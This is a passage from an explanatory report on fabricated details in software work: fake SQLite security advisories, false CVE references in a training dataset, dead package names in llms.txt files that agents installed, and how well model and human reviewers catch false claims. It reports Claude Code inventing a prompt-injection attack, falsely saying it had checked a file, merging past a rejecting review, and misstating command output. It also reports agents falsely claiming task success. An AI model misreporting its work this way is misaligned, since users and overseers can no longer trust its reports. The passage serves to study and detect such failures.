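| 9.8 | `exprComputeOperands()` in version 3.41.0 | No such function until 2025 | Ran normally |
| 9.8 | A repair to `expr.c` in version 3.51.3 | No change to that file since 3.51.2 | Invalid command |
| 9.1 | Lines 1012 and 1026 of `expr.c` | A comment and an unrelated request for memory | Ran normally |
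| 8.8 | `jsonBlobEdit()` in version 3.41.0 | No such function until a later version | Invalid input |
| 7.5 | Lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c` | A file of 2,706 lines | Invalid input |
| 7.5 | A function that takes one argument | The same function with two arguments | Ran normally |

A program could have caught most of these errors by looking up the function, line or repair, but only in the right version. A search of the newest SQLite source for `exprComputeOperands()` would probably have found the function. Lines 1012 and 1026 exist in version 3.41.0, so someone had to read them to learn that they were unrelated to the alleged error.

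JFrog also audited all 55 advisories from the same account and concluded that 54 were complete fabrications. The other one described a real bug. Berger gives detailed evidence for the six in the table but not for the rest.

### How the advisories became official records

Nobody had to reproduce a bug before the advisories became official records. According to Berger, MITRE does not verify who submits a report through its public form, and anyone can propose a severity score. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database used to examine new entries by hand, but cut back in February 2024 after a surge in reports.

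In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) points out that organisations assigning CVE numbers for other people's software often lack the money, or the software itself, to verify a report. They trust the submitter to have verified it, an arrangement Coopersmith describes as an honour system.

If the several organisations that gave high ratings each worked mainly from the same description, they could all have made the same mistake, just as two reviewers can when they see only the pull request. Their ratings may still have looked like independent confirmation.

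The SQLite developers learned of the advisories from other people. SQLite's lead developer wrote on 29 July that security analysts had begun sending emails about them that morning, in a thread on the project's forum titled *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the advisories through Claude, which concluded that they were "fabricated".

Coopersmith reported on 31 July that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, including advisories about a photo library and an audio library. The false entries were gone by 4 August, when someone asked whether MITRE had contacted the SQLite project, as the rules for assigning CVE numbers would have required. Hipp replied that MITRE had not tried to. He credited the removal to complaints from other organisations, and wrote that MITRE ignored those from SQLite's own developers.

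It is unclear from the three accounts whether the rejected batch included the advisory about a real bug. If it did, MITRE removed a true record along with the false ones.

Another contributor to the thread said that some projects, including curl and Rust, now assign CVE numbers for their own software. Doing the same would let SQLite's developers examine a report before it became an official entry. Hipp looked at the procedure and decided it involved too much bureaucracy.

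### Whether an AI model wrote them

The evidence that the advisories are false is much stronger than the evidence that an AI model wrote them. Berger ran the combined advisories through GPTZero, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, and it classified them as AI-generated. The confident descriptions of nonexistent code also resemble the errors that models make. But such detectors can be wrong, and a person could have invented the same details. SUSE's test with Claude checked only whether the reports were true.

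This account's reports had already attracted suspicion when JFrog examined them, so the 54 fabrications in 55 advisories don't indicate the error rate of security advisories in general. SQLite was also unusually easy to check, because it has a public history of every change, an official list of known weaknesses and developers who respond quickly. A more careful fabrication about a less familiar program might have gone undetected for longer.

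Berger warns that a false advisory could also mislead a coding agent. An agent told to fix the weakness might search for the missing function and then change sound code instead. Berger reports no case of this happening.

### Incident records in the SecureCode dataset

Outsiders exposed the SQLite advisories within days. SecureCode's publishers found the false records in their dataset when they checked their own work, but only after they had released the dataset and trained models on it.

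SecureCode is an open dataset for teaching models to write secure code. Each example includes a developer's request, an insecure program, a secure alternative and testing advice. The accompanying paper stated that every example was tied to a documented security incident and had CVE references. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed*, a post by the publishers, describes an audit that found this was untrue of a large share of the examples.

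The publishers had AI agents try to refute each claim. In the dataset's web security part, they checked all 1,379 references to CVE entries and incidents against public sources. They removed 802 CVE numbers that did not match the weakness in the example, and found the correct number for only 21 of these. They also corrected 810 incident descriptions, rewriting 378 to match the real event and relabelling the other 432 as representative examples not based on a specific public incident.

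Checking that a CVE number exists may not catch one attached to the wrong weakness. If an example about password storage cited an entry about file uploads, the number would still lead to a genuine entry, so someone would have to read that entry and compare it with the example.

The publishers had also copied severity scores from some of the CVE entries that the wrong numbers pointed to, so an example could have the official score for an unrelated weakness. Anyone who checked the score against the CVE entry would have found that it matched.

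Of the 747 examples about AI security, 613 (82%) had a "real world example" field that read like a report of an actual breach. These fields gave exact costs and numbers of stolen records for unnamed victims. The publishers concluded that the statistics were invented. They traced 14 of the fields to real incidents and relabelled the other 599 as representative scenarios.

Readers would have had trouble reaching that conclusion themselves. If a description says that an unnamed company lost a precise sum, readers can't verify the claim because they have no company record to check it against, even if the publishers had enough information to establish that it was fabricated.

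The code was much more accurate than the metadata. A review of 1,412 web examples found defects in 25 (1.8%). In seven of these, the supposedly secure program still had the weakness it was meant to remove. The publishers also removed three of the original 750 AI examples. One was a program for deleting passwords and other secrets from training data. It was supposed to recognise secrets by how random they looked, but its measure of randomness was always zero, so it never deleted anything.

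The publishers revised the paper. They also retrained the ten models in the SecureCode family on the corrected dataset, mainly because the earlier versions had learned from the faulty programs. They considered the invented statistics less harmful to training because they were in a metadata field, not in the lessons.

The publishers carried out the audit themselves and had agents do much of the checking, so the counts depend partly on how well those agents searched. The post also does not explain how the false references got into the dataset, so it can't be used to estimate how often any particular model invents them.

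### Unregistered names in company documentation

An agent can also pick up a bad package name from a company's own documentation. Many websites now publish an `llms.txt` file, which summarises the site for AI agents. For software products, it often includes installation commands. If a command names an unregistered package, anyone can register that name and decide what the command installs.

In August 2026, security researcher Alon Hertz and colleagues searched files from 6,214 websites for the names of packages and web domains that nobody had registered. The sites belonged to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. The researchers found at least one such name in each of 120 files, all on different sites, or about 2% of the sites. Schneier (2026) quotes a news report of these findings in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate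 Networks*.

Schneier's quotation gives the number of files in the study as 8,265, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565. Tom's Hardware also reports 237 faulty references, so some of the 120 files presumably contained more than one.

The researchers then registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when installed. The first signal arrived within four minutes, from a network that Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's. A second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. The fullest summary of the results is *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), which is in Japanese.

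A few dozen more signals came in over time, some from start-ups. The test packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

The researchers also ran laboratory tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents. In some tests, the task gave only the name of a software vendor, without a link to its documentation, and the agent found the documentation itself and installed the unregistered package.

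### Invented, outdated or misread

The study does not show how many of the 237 references came from something an AI model invented. Tom's Hardware lists several kinds, including packages that no longer exist, packages that do not exist yet, misspelled names and software that has moved. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds another possible cause, documentation that a model hallucinated. Neither article gives a count for each category.

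In an interview that a reader quotes below Schneier's post, Hertz emphasised that the instructions can be harmless when a company writes them but become dangerous if the company later gives up the package or domain and someone else claims it. Such references are outdated rather than fabricated. The expired domain registrations and abandoned web-hosting addresses in the study fit this description.

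Software other than a language model may also write these files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files from across the web and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. That sample is much broader than Hertz's, so the proportion may not hold for large companies. But a plugin that copies an old installation command into a new file can spread a dead package name without inventing anything.

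The clearest case of actual malware involved a real, current command name. Clerk, which provides login services, had documentation for agents that led them to the command by its short name. The command came from the package `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, but Clerk had no npm package with that short name.

`npx`, a tool for running npm packages, first looks for a command on the user's computer. If it doesn't find it there, it can download and run a package of that name from the registry. A third party had registered the short name on npm for a package that collected information about the user's computer and sent it elsewhere. An agent that followed the documentation without first installing Clerk's real package could have run the malicious one.

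Clerk corrected the documentation after the researchers reported the problem, and now tells users to install `@clerk/eslint-plugin` by its full name. A similar confusion affected early counts of invented Python packages, when researchers mistook the import name `cv2` for a package name.

The test shows that agents at real companies installed packages from unknown owners because official documentation named those packages. An attacker does not have to guess which names a model will invent, as in slopsquatting, because some usable names are already in public files. The results do not include a rate at which agents install unregistered packages, since nobody knows how many agents read the faulty instructions and ignored them. The reports also do not give the share of signals that came from agents, and outsiders can't confirm which networks sent the signals because the companies' names are not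 public.

### An invented attack in a developer's session

Developers' own accounts sometimes include details missing from surveys and pull requests. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, a post by therealjhuber about events on 30 May 2026, describes building an app with two agents. Claude Code wrote each change, Codex reviewed it, and the system merged it automatically if the review passed. The developer, who signs as Jeff, kept control of risky merges.

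Codex, the second model, found six bugs in an earlier pull request that a first review had missed. On the night in question, it found a problem in a documentation change and rejected the merge. But Claude had issued the merge command in the same batch as the command that read Codex's verdict, so the change went in anyway. Claude fixed the problem in a follow-up.

While preparing that follow-up, Claude drafted a pull request description in which it reported a prompt injection, an attempt to control an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads. Claude wrote that the instructions were meant to make it change a setting in Git, the program that records a project's edits, and that it had checked the real file and nothing had run. Two minutes later, it searched for the malicious text, found nothing and withdrew the claim before publishing it.

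Twelve minutes later, Claude told Jeff that a similar attack had appeared in a different file and asked what to do. Jeff chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude searched the files again, found no match and admitted that it had made up the attack.

Jeff then asked Claude for a summary of the work for a new session and said it must contain no hallucinations. Claude wrote that a command had returned a long series of numbers, when the command had returned an empty list. Claude noticed and corrected the error when it reread the document.

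Claude's admissions are not strong evidence on their own, because an agent that can invent an attack can also wrongly agree that it invented one. The file searches found no trace of the text, which is better evidence than either the admissions or the claim in the first description that Claude had checked the file, since that claim was part of a false report.

The review missed the false statements because it examined proposed changes, while the statements reached Jeff by another route. Claude withdrew the first false claim before publishing the description, and made the other two in a question to Jeff and in the summary. Nothing in the post indicates that Codex reviewed either of those, so the post does not show that Codex approved a fabrication. Jeff also points out that a second model cannot protect a user if the first misreports the second's verdict.

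Jeff suspects that the long session and the many warnings about prompt injection in the instructions contributed. This is plausible, but one session isn't enough to test it. The same Claude agent extracted the post's quotations from its transcript, so the account depends partly on the agent whose reliability is in question. People are also more likely to write about a night like this than about an uneventful one, so the post isn't evidence of how often such inventions occur.

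### What exposed each case

In each case, someone had to compare the statement with a record outside it.

| Case | Where the detail got through | Why someone checked | Record that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite advisories | CVE catalogue and severity ratings | Analysts doubted critical reports | Source code of the cited versions |
| SecureCode | Published dataset and paper | The publishers audited their own claims | CVE entries and public accounts of incidents |
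| Company documentation | Official websites, then agents | Researchers searched for names they could claim | Package and domain registries |
| Invented attack | A question to the developer | The developer became suspicious | Files from the session |

Whether anyone checked depended partly on chance. Analysts might not have noticed a false advisory with a low severity score, and Jeff might have investigated the supposed attack for much longer before asking whether it was real. For company documentation, however, the researchers could look up every name without first finding one suspicious.

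AI models also helped expose some of the errors. SUSE used Claude to assess the advisories, SecureCode's publishers used agents to challenge their references, and Claude's file searches found no sign of the attack it had reported. A model can therefore help find fabricated details, including its own, when it has the relevant record and a reason to consult it.

Once someone had the record, some cases took more work to check than others. Counting the lines in `json.c` was enough to disprove one SQLite advisory, and a registry lookup was enough to show that a package was unregistered. Finding SecureCode's mismatched CVE numbers required reading both the entry and the example. For Clerk's command, a lookup would have been falsely reassuring, because by the time the researchers found the problem, a package with that name existed and was malware.

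## How much review by a second model catches

Yang and colleagues tested how many false or unsupported claims a second model finds in an agent's work report when it can read the record of the session. They used GPT-6 Astra as the reviewer in two ways. In the plain version, they asked it, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" In the structured check, which they call FaithDetector, the model had to list each claim, compare it with the record and give a verdict with evidence. They also told it what kinds of error to look for, based on their catalogue of false claims. In both versions, the model had the full report and the session record up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint.

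On 2,356 claims from 409 of the hand-labelled reports, the structured check flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and the plain request flagged 59.71%. Precision was 90.93% for the structured check and 78.75% for the plain request.

| | Plain request | Structured check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims missed, per 100 | 40 | 13 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, per 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong alarms, per 100 alarms | 21 | 9 |

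These rates imply that the plain request missed about one unfaithful claim for every two reports, while the structured check missed about one for every six or seven. At the same error rates, if only 2% of the claims had been unfaithful instead of roughly a fifth, more than half of the claims the structured check flagged would have been faithful.

One report said that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. The structured check caught the difference, while the plain request turned up no clear problem in that part of the report.

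The structured check also raised a false alarm about a claim that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`, a file that records exact package versions. In the trajectory, the file was missing beforehand and the installation succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because npm normally creates this file, but the structured check flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Whether this counts as an error depends on how much evidence a claim needs.

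Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. If the researchers and the detector both missed a false claim, the test would count the detector as correct for not flagging it, which would make its recall look too high.

The experiment also can't show which part of the structured check helped. The list of error types may have helped, or it may have been enough to have the model examine every claim instead of naming a few problems and stopping. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) provides some separate evidence for checking claims one at a time. It found that notes accompanying a change can sway a model's verdict on it. When the notes were wrong, having the model check each one against the code in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

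### Judging success from a transcript

A second model can miss false claims even when it has access to the trajectory. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund that was never recorded in the database. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and 616 of those failures ended with a false claim of success.

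Five models acted as judges and rated how likely each run was to have failed. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best score for any judge with any set of instructions was 0.64, and even giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it.

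Confident closing language clearly affected the scores. Three of the judges gave failed runs lower failure scores when the agent ended by claiming success than when it admitted the problem. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some gap is reasonable because an admission is useful evidence of failure, but the gap was about as large when Advani excluded runs with explicit admissions.

However, the closing message does not explain most of the judges' poor performance. Removing it raised the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.58 to 0.64, but made little difference to some of the others. When the judges saw only the user's requests and the results of the agent's commands, none scored above 0.61. The judges apparently had trouble working out from the record whether the agent had done what the user needed.

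A simple classifier trained on the words in closing messages did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs for a person to check, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test but nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught little more than a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores, 0.83 against 0.64, are the better comparison because AUROC does not depend on how common the errors are.

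A second test used AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, and the best judge scored 0.54. Every run in that test had failed, and the judges had to separate agents that recorded a success from agents that recorded a failure. A judge that recognised every run as a failure would also have scored about 0.5, so this result is weak evidence of whether judges can detect failure.

Several differences could explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better in Yang and colleagues' test. It is newer than any of Advani's judges, and it had to check statements instead of deciding whether a whole task had succeeded. Yang and colleagues also labelled claims by reading the trajectory, so a careful reader of it could find every error they counted, whereas Advani's labels depended on whether the database ended up in the required state, which may be harder to tell from a transcript.

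### When the reviewer sees only the change

Many model reviewers receive only the diff and the description. They could still catch the "infinite scroll" error, because the button is in the code, but not the agent's false report that a service was "deployed and healthy" while the old version was running, because that evidence was in the trajectory. Yang and colleagues did not test their detector without the trajectory, so it is unknown how much less it would catch.

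People also find some generated text hard to check. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had small models write review comments and commit messages for code changes, then judged by hand whether each text fitted the change. Depending on the model, they could not decide on 22% to 43% of the review comments because they needed more facts about the project. The figure was 6% to 16% for commit messages, which mostly describe the change itself.

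*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had a model check review comments against the diff and counted a claim as grounded only if the diff fully supported it. Applied to pull request descriptions, that rule would always reject "All tests pass", because a diff never contains a test run. Suppose 100 descriptions make this claim and ten are wrong. A reviewer that sees only the diff has no good basis for picking out the ten, so it can either flag all 100 and raise 90 false alarms or accept all 100 and miss ten errors.

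### Choosing a reviewer from another developer

A model from a different company may catch errors that the first model missed. The formula for two reviewers shows that this helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second test, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

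After accounting for accuracy and some other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first test, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

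A newer study of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

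These tests measure answers to set questions, and a reviewer looking for errors in a document may behave differently. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

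In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and neither found another 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3, so a model from a second developer helped, but less than a reviewer whose misses were independent of the first model's would have.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from using a reviewer from a different developer, because GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer in this comparison. On 29 of the 30 pieces, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, found 20% to 24% of the errors per review, fewer than the 27% that Claude found in its own work.

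Song's scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program credited each review partly by matching its words to Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the model that writes code with the model that reviews it can turn a gain in test scores into a loss. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A second model read each solution, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The study used hidden tests to score the results.

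| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, and its reviews of GPT-5.5's work helped most. GPT-5.5 also improved its own work considerably, so most of the benefit did not require a second developer. GPT-5.5 broke more solutions than it fixed when it reviewed Claude's work. A reviewer that only leaves comments would do less direct damage, because someone could reject a bad suggestion.

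Neither experiment specifically tested invented package names or false work reports. Together with the multiple-choice results, they suggest choosing a reviewer mainly for how well it does the particular job. Using a model from a different developer seems to be a smaller advantage.

### Invented details in review comments

Model reviewers also hallucinate. Liu and colleagues judged 43% to 47% of the review comments in their study to be hallucinated, a broad category that included comments that only summarised the change. About a quarter of all comments contradicted the code. One was an instruction to replace `orderPathKey` with `orderPath`, although `orderPathKey` appeared nowhere in the change. The three models were small and the researchers had trained them for the task, so these rates do not apply to current commercial reviewers.

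A false comment can sound like sensible security advice. In an example from Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, a model generated a warning that a change was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The change only altered how the program waited for a user's details and involved no database query.

Developers' replies provide some evidence about commercial tools. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex and read the discussions under 470 that developers had left unresolved. Developers had rejected 67 of the 470 as incorrect, and the researchers classified four of those 67 as hallucinations. In one, the agent warned that a change had removed Java setup steps and would break the build, and the developer replied that the steps had never existed.

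The count of four hallucinations in 470 may be too low, because the other 63 incorrect comments included warnings about problems that did not exist, which another study might also call hallucinations. Developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

A reviewer can also wrongly call a real detail invented. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers made 1,995 comments that did not match a planted error. A keyword search classified 136 of these as claims that a real feature or tool did not exist, though Song did not check the classification by hand. One possible cause is that the reviewer's training included less about the tool.

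### Coverage and cost

A structured check that misses 13 of every 100 unfaithful claims is still useful if the alternative is no review, because it finds 87 that might otherwise reach the user. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review activity on 61% of them. Some maintainers may have read the changes without commenting, but a model could review every pull request and read the agent's whole trajectory each time, which few people would have time to do.

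Review by a second model is cheap. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, it added 12 to 25 cents per problem and took 29 to 74 seconds. Reviewing real pull requests and long trajectories would cost more. Using a better model to write the code is sometimes cheaper than adding a reviewer. Claude working alone passed 91.4% of the problems for 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer passed 89.7% for 44 cents each.

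Another model can filter out some of the false comments. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested this on review comments at the software company Atlassian. The best version of the filter identified comments that the diff did not support with 85% precision and 85% recall. The average cost across versions was about one cent per comment.

Developers also act on much of what model reviewers write. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, they marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. A resolved comment wasn't necessarily right, because developers can mark one as resolved without changing the code. But some useful comments stay unresolved, and in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions, the developer had accepted the suggestion or dealt with the problem.

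Coverage also matters for dataset records, since one person may be responsible for hundreds of them. The World Bank's *Metadata Reviewer* uses five agents to check each record. The first looks for errors, the second searches again for missed errors, and the third removes false alarms. The last two sort the remaining problems by type and severity. The documentation gives no accuracy figures. All five agents run on the same model, so the second search may miss many of the same errors as the first. The agents also receive only the metadata, so they can detect conflicting dates in a record but cannot check those dates against the data.

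## How people review agents' work

Someone reviewing an agent's change can open the issue, ask a colleague what users reported, or try the new feature. Most developers say they check AI-written code in some way, but interviews suggest they often judge the work by things the agent produced, such as its plan, test results and summary.

### What developers say in surveys

Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses to its annual developer survey, and 14,304 respondents answered a question about how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work.

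| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the respondents therefore trust AI output when it is easy to verify. Running a function to see if it works can be easy, but confirming that a security advisory covers a particular package takes a separate search. The answers do not show what people do when the output is hard to verify.

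Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025. The 87% combines all four answers that begin with "I trust it", including one that limits trust to low-risk tasks. The 31% seems to come from a question with different answer options, which may explain much of the increase.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 93% of 13,945 respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI tools to cite their sources. A citation helps only if someone opens it, and fewer people may do that. In the same survey, 16% reported visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer. The company has a commercial interest in this topic because it licenses its questions and answers for use in AI. The respondents are also not a random sample, because people chose to take part and the company advertised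 the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026).

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) has more direct evidence about checking. Sonar sells SonarQube, an automatic code checker that the report promotes. In October 2025, it surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the previous year. Of these, 48% completely agreed and 27% somewhat agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it".

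Sonar concludes that only 48% of respondents always check AI-generated code before committing it. But someone who "somewhat agrees" that they always check may do so almost every time, so the 14% who disagreed are clearer evidence of unchecked code. A colleague may also review the code after the commit and before the merge.

Sonar reports that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. That figure includes everyone who did not completely agree with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", even those who somewhat agreed.

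In the same survey, 61% of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it took less.

None of these questions separates the code from its accompanying text. But among people whose teams used AI to write documentation, 74% rated it very or extremely effective, the highest figure for any of 11 tasks. The figure for writing new code was 55%. Developers who think AI is better at explaining code than writing it may read its explanations less critically.

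### What people take on trust

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells the Copilot agent.

The interviewed developers mostly reviewed an agent's work after it had finished and rarely watched it in progress. By contrast, 57% of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary. The difference may be due to task size, since the interviewed developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

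*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Developers can recognise these problems because they know what they wanted, but that knowledge is less help in spotting an invented version number in an otherwise suitable change.

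Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work. One was treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. A developer who does this can miss an intended change that the agent never made, such as the missing tooltip in Yang and colleagues' data.

Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One participant said test results are easier to review than code. Another would ignore the code entirely if a person had reviewed the tests and taken full responsibility for them. But *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before giving an AI tool a task. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence that the code is correct.

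Participants also skimmed the agent's output, its reasons for each step and its summary of the changes. One developer compared the work with the reasons and summary and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". That comparison cannot reveal a false statement about anything outside the change. The developer also looked over the functions in the code before submitting it.

The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer usually had to trust the model about libraries they had never used, where an invented function or package would be hardest to recognise. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems for package names, because Churilov found 104 nonexistent names that all five tested models had produced.

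Not everyone relied on these shortcuts. One participant read and approved every line of serious work, and another sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary way to handle the amount of material, not as laziness. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common each shortcut is, and most participants worked at well-funded technology companies.

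Experienced users seem aware that review can fail. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and the most common concern, selected by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Description style and reviewers' responses

Agents describe their pull requests in different styles, and reviewers may respond to the style as well as the content. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents on 11 features, including the size of the change, the length of the description, and its use of headings, lists and polite phrases.

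| Agent | Requests merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | About 2 hours |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, and its pull requests had the highest merge rate and the shortest completion time. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clearly organised descriptions may help reviewers understand changes faster, but they emphasise that they found only a correlation. Codex also made smaller changes with fewer commits, which are easier to review regardless of how the agent describes them.

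With only five agents, any other difference between them could explain the pattern, such as the projects they worked on or the difficulty of their tasks. Cursor is also a counterexample, because it used the fewest headings and lists and received the largest share of negative comments, yet came second on both merge rate and speed.

None of the 11 features measures accuracy. A tidy list of packages would count as equally well structured whether or not one of them was invented.

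The one-minute median for Codex leaves little time to read a linked guide or look up an advisory, but some developers may have reviewed the work before opening the pull request. After Watanabe and colleagues removed bots and blank entries, comments remained on only 7,408 pull requests, or 22%.

### Experiments with human reviewers

Surveys and review records cannot show how many errors people miss, and no controlled experiment appears to have tested invented metadata separately from other errors. There is therefore no reliable data on how often people detect it, how long they take, or whether a polished summary makes them less likely to notice it.

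The user study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined who treated a passing check as sufficient when building features with a coding agent. The agent edited the file directly. Participants had to pass a set of hidden checks before handing off each feature, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could stop once they had a pass, or they could inspect the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

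Participants in this study could reopen a written list of every requirement at any time. Someone reviewing an invented link or package has to think to check an outside record and then find it, so the participants' performance may not predict how well people detect false metadata.

To test directly whether reviewers catch fabrications, researchers could give them the same diff with either an accurate description or one containing a known false detail. Varying the polish of the writing separately would show whether good prose makes errors harder to notice. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who questioned every statement would catch every error but waste a lot of time.

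### What human review catches

Human review helps largely because people know their own projects. Every false claim in Yang and colleagues' catalogue was exposed because a user objected. Developers also rejected false warnings from review agents, including one about Java setup steps that had never existed. Checks by other people led to the removal of the false SQLite advisories.

Projects also rejected most of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged for mismatched descriptions, though many of those were probably unfinished drafts. The projects merged the other 115.

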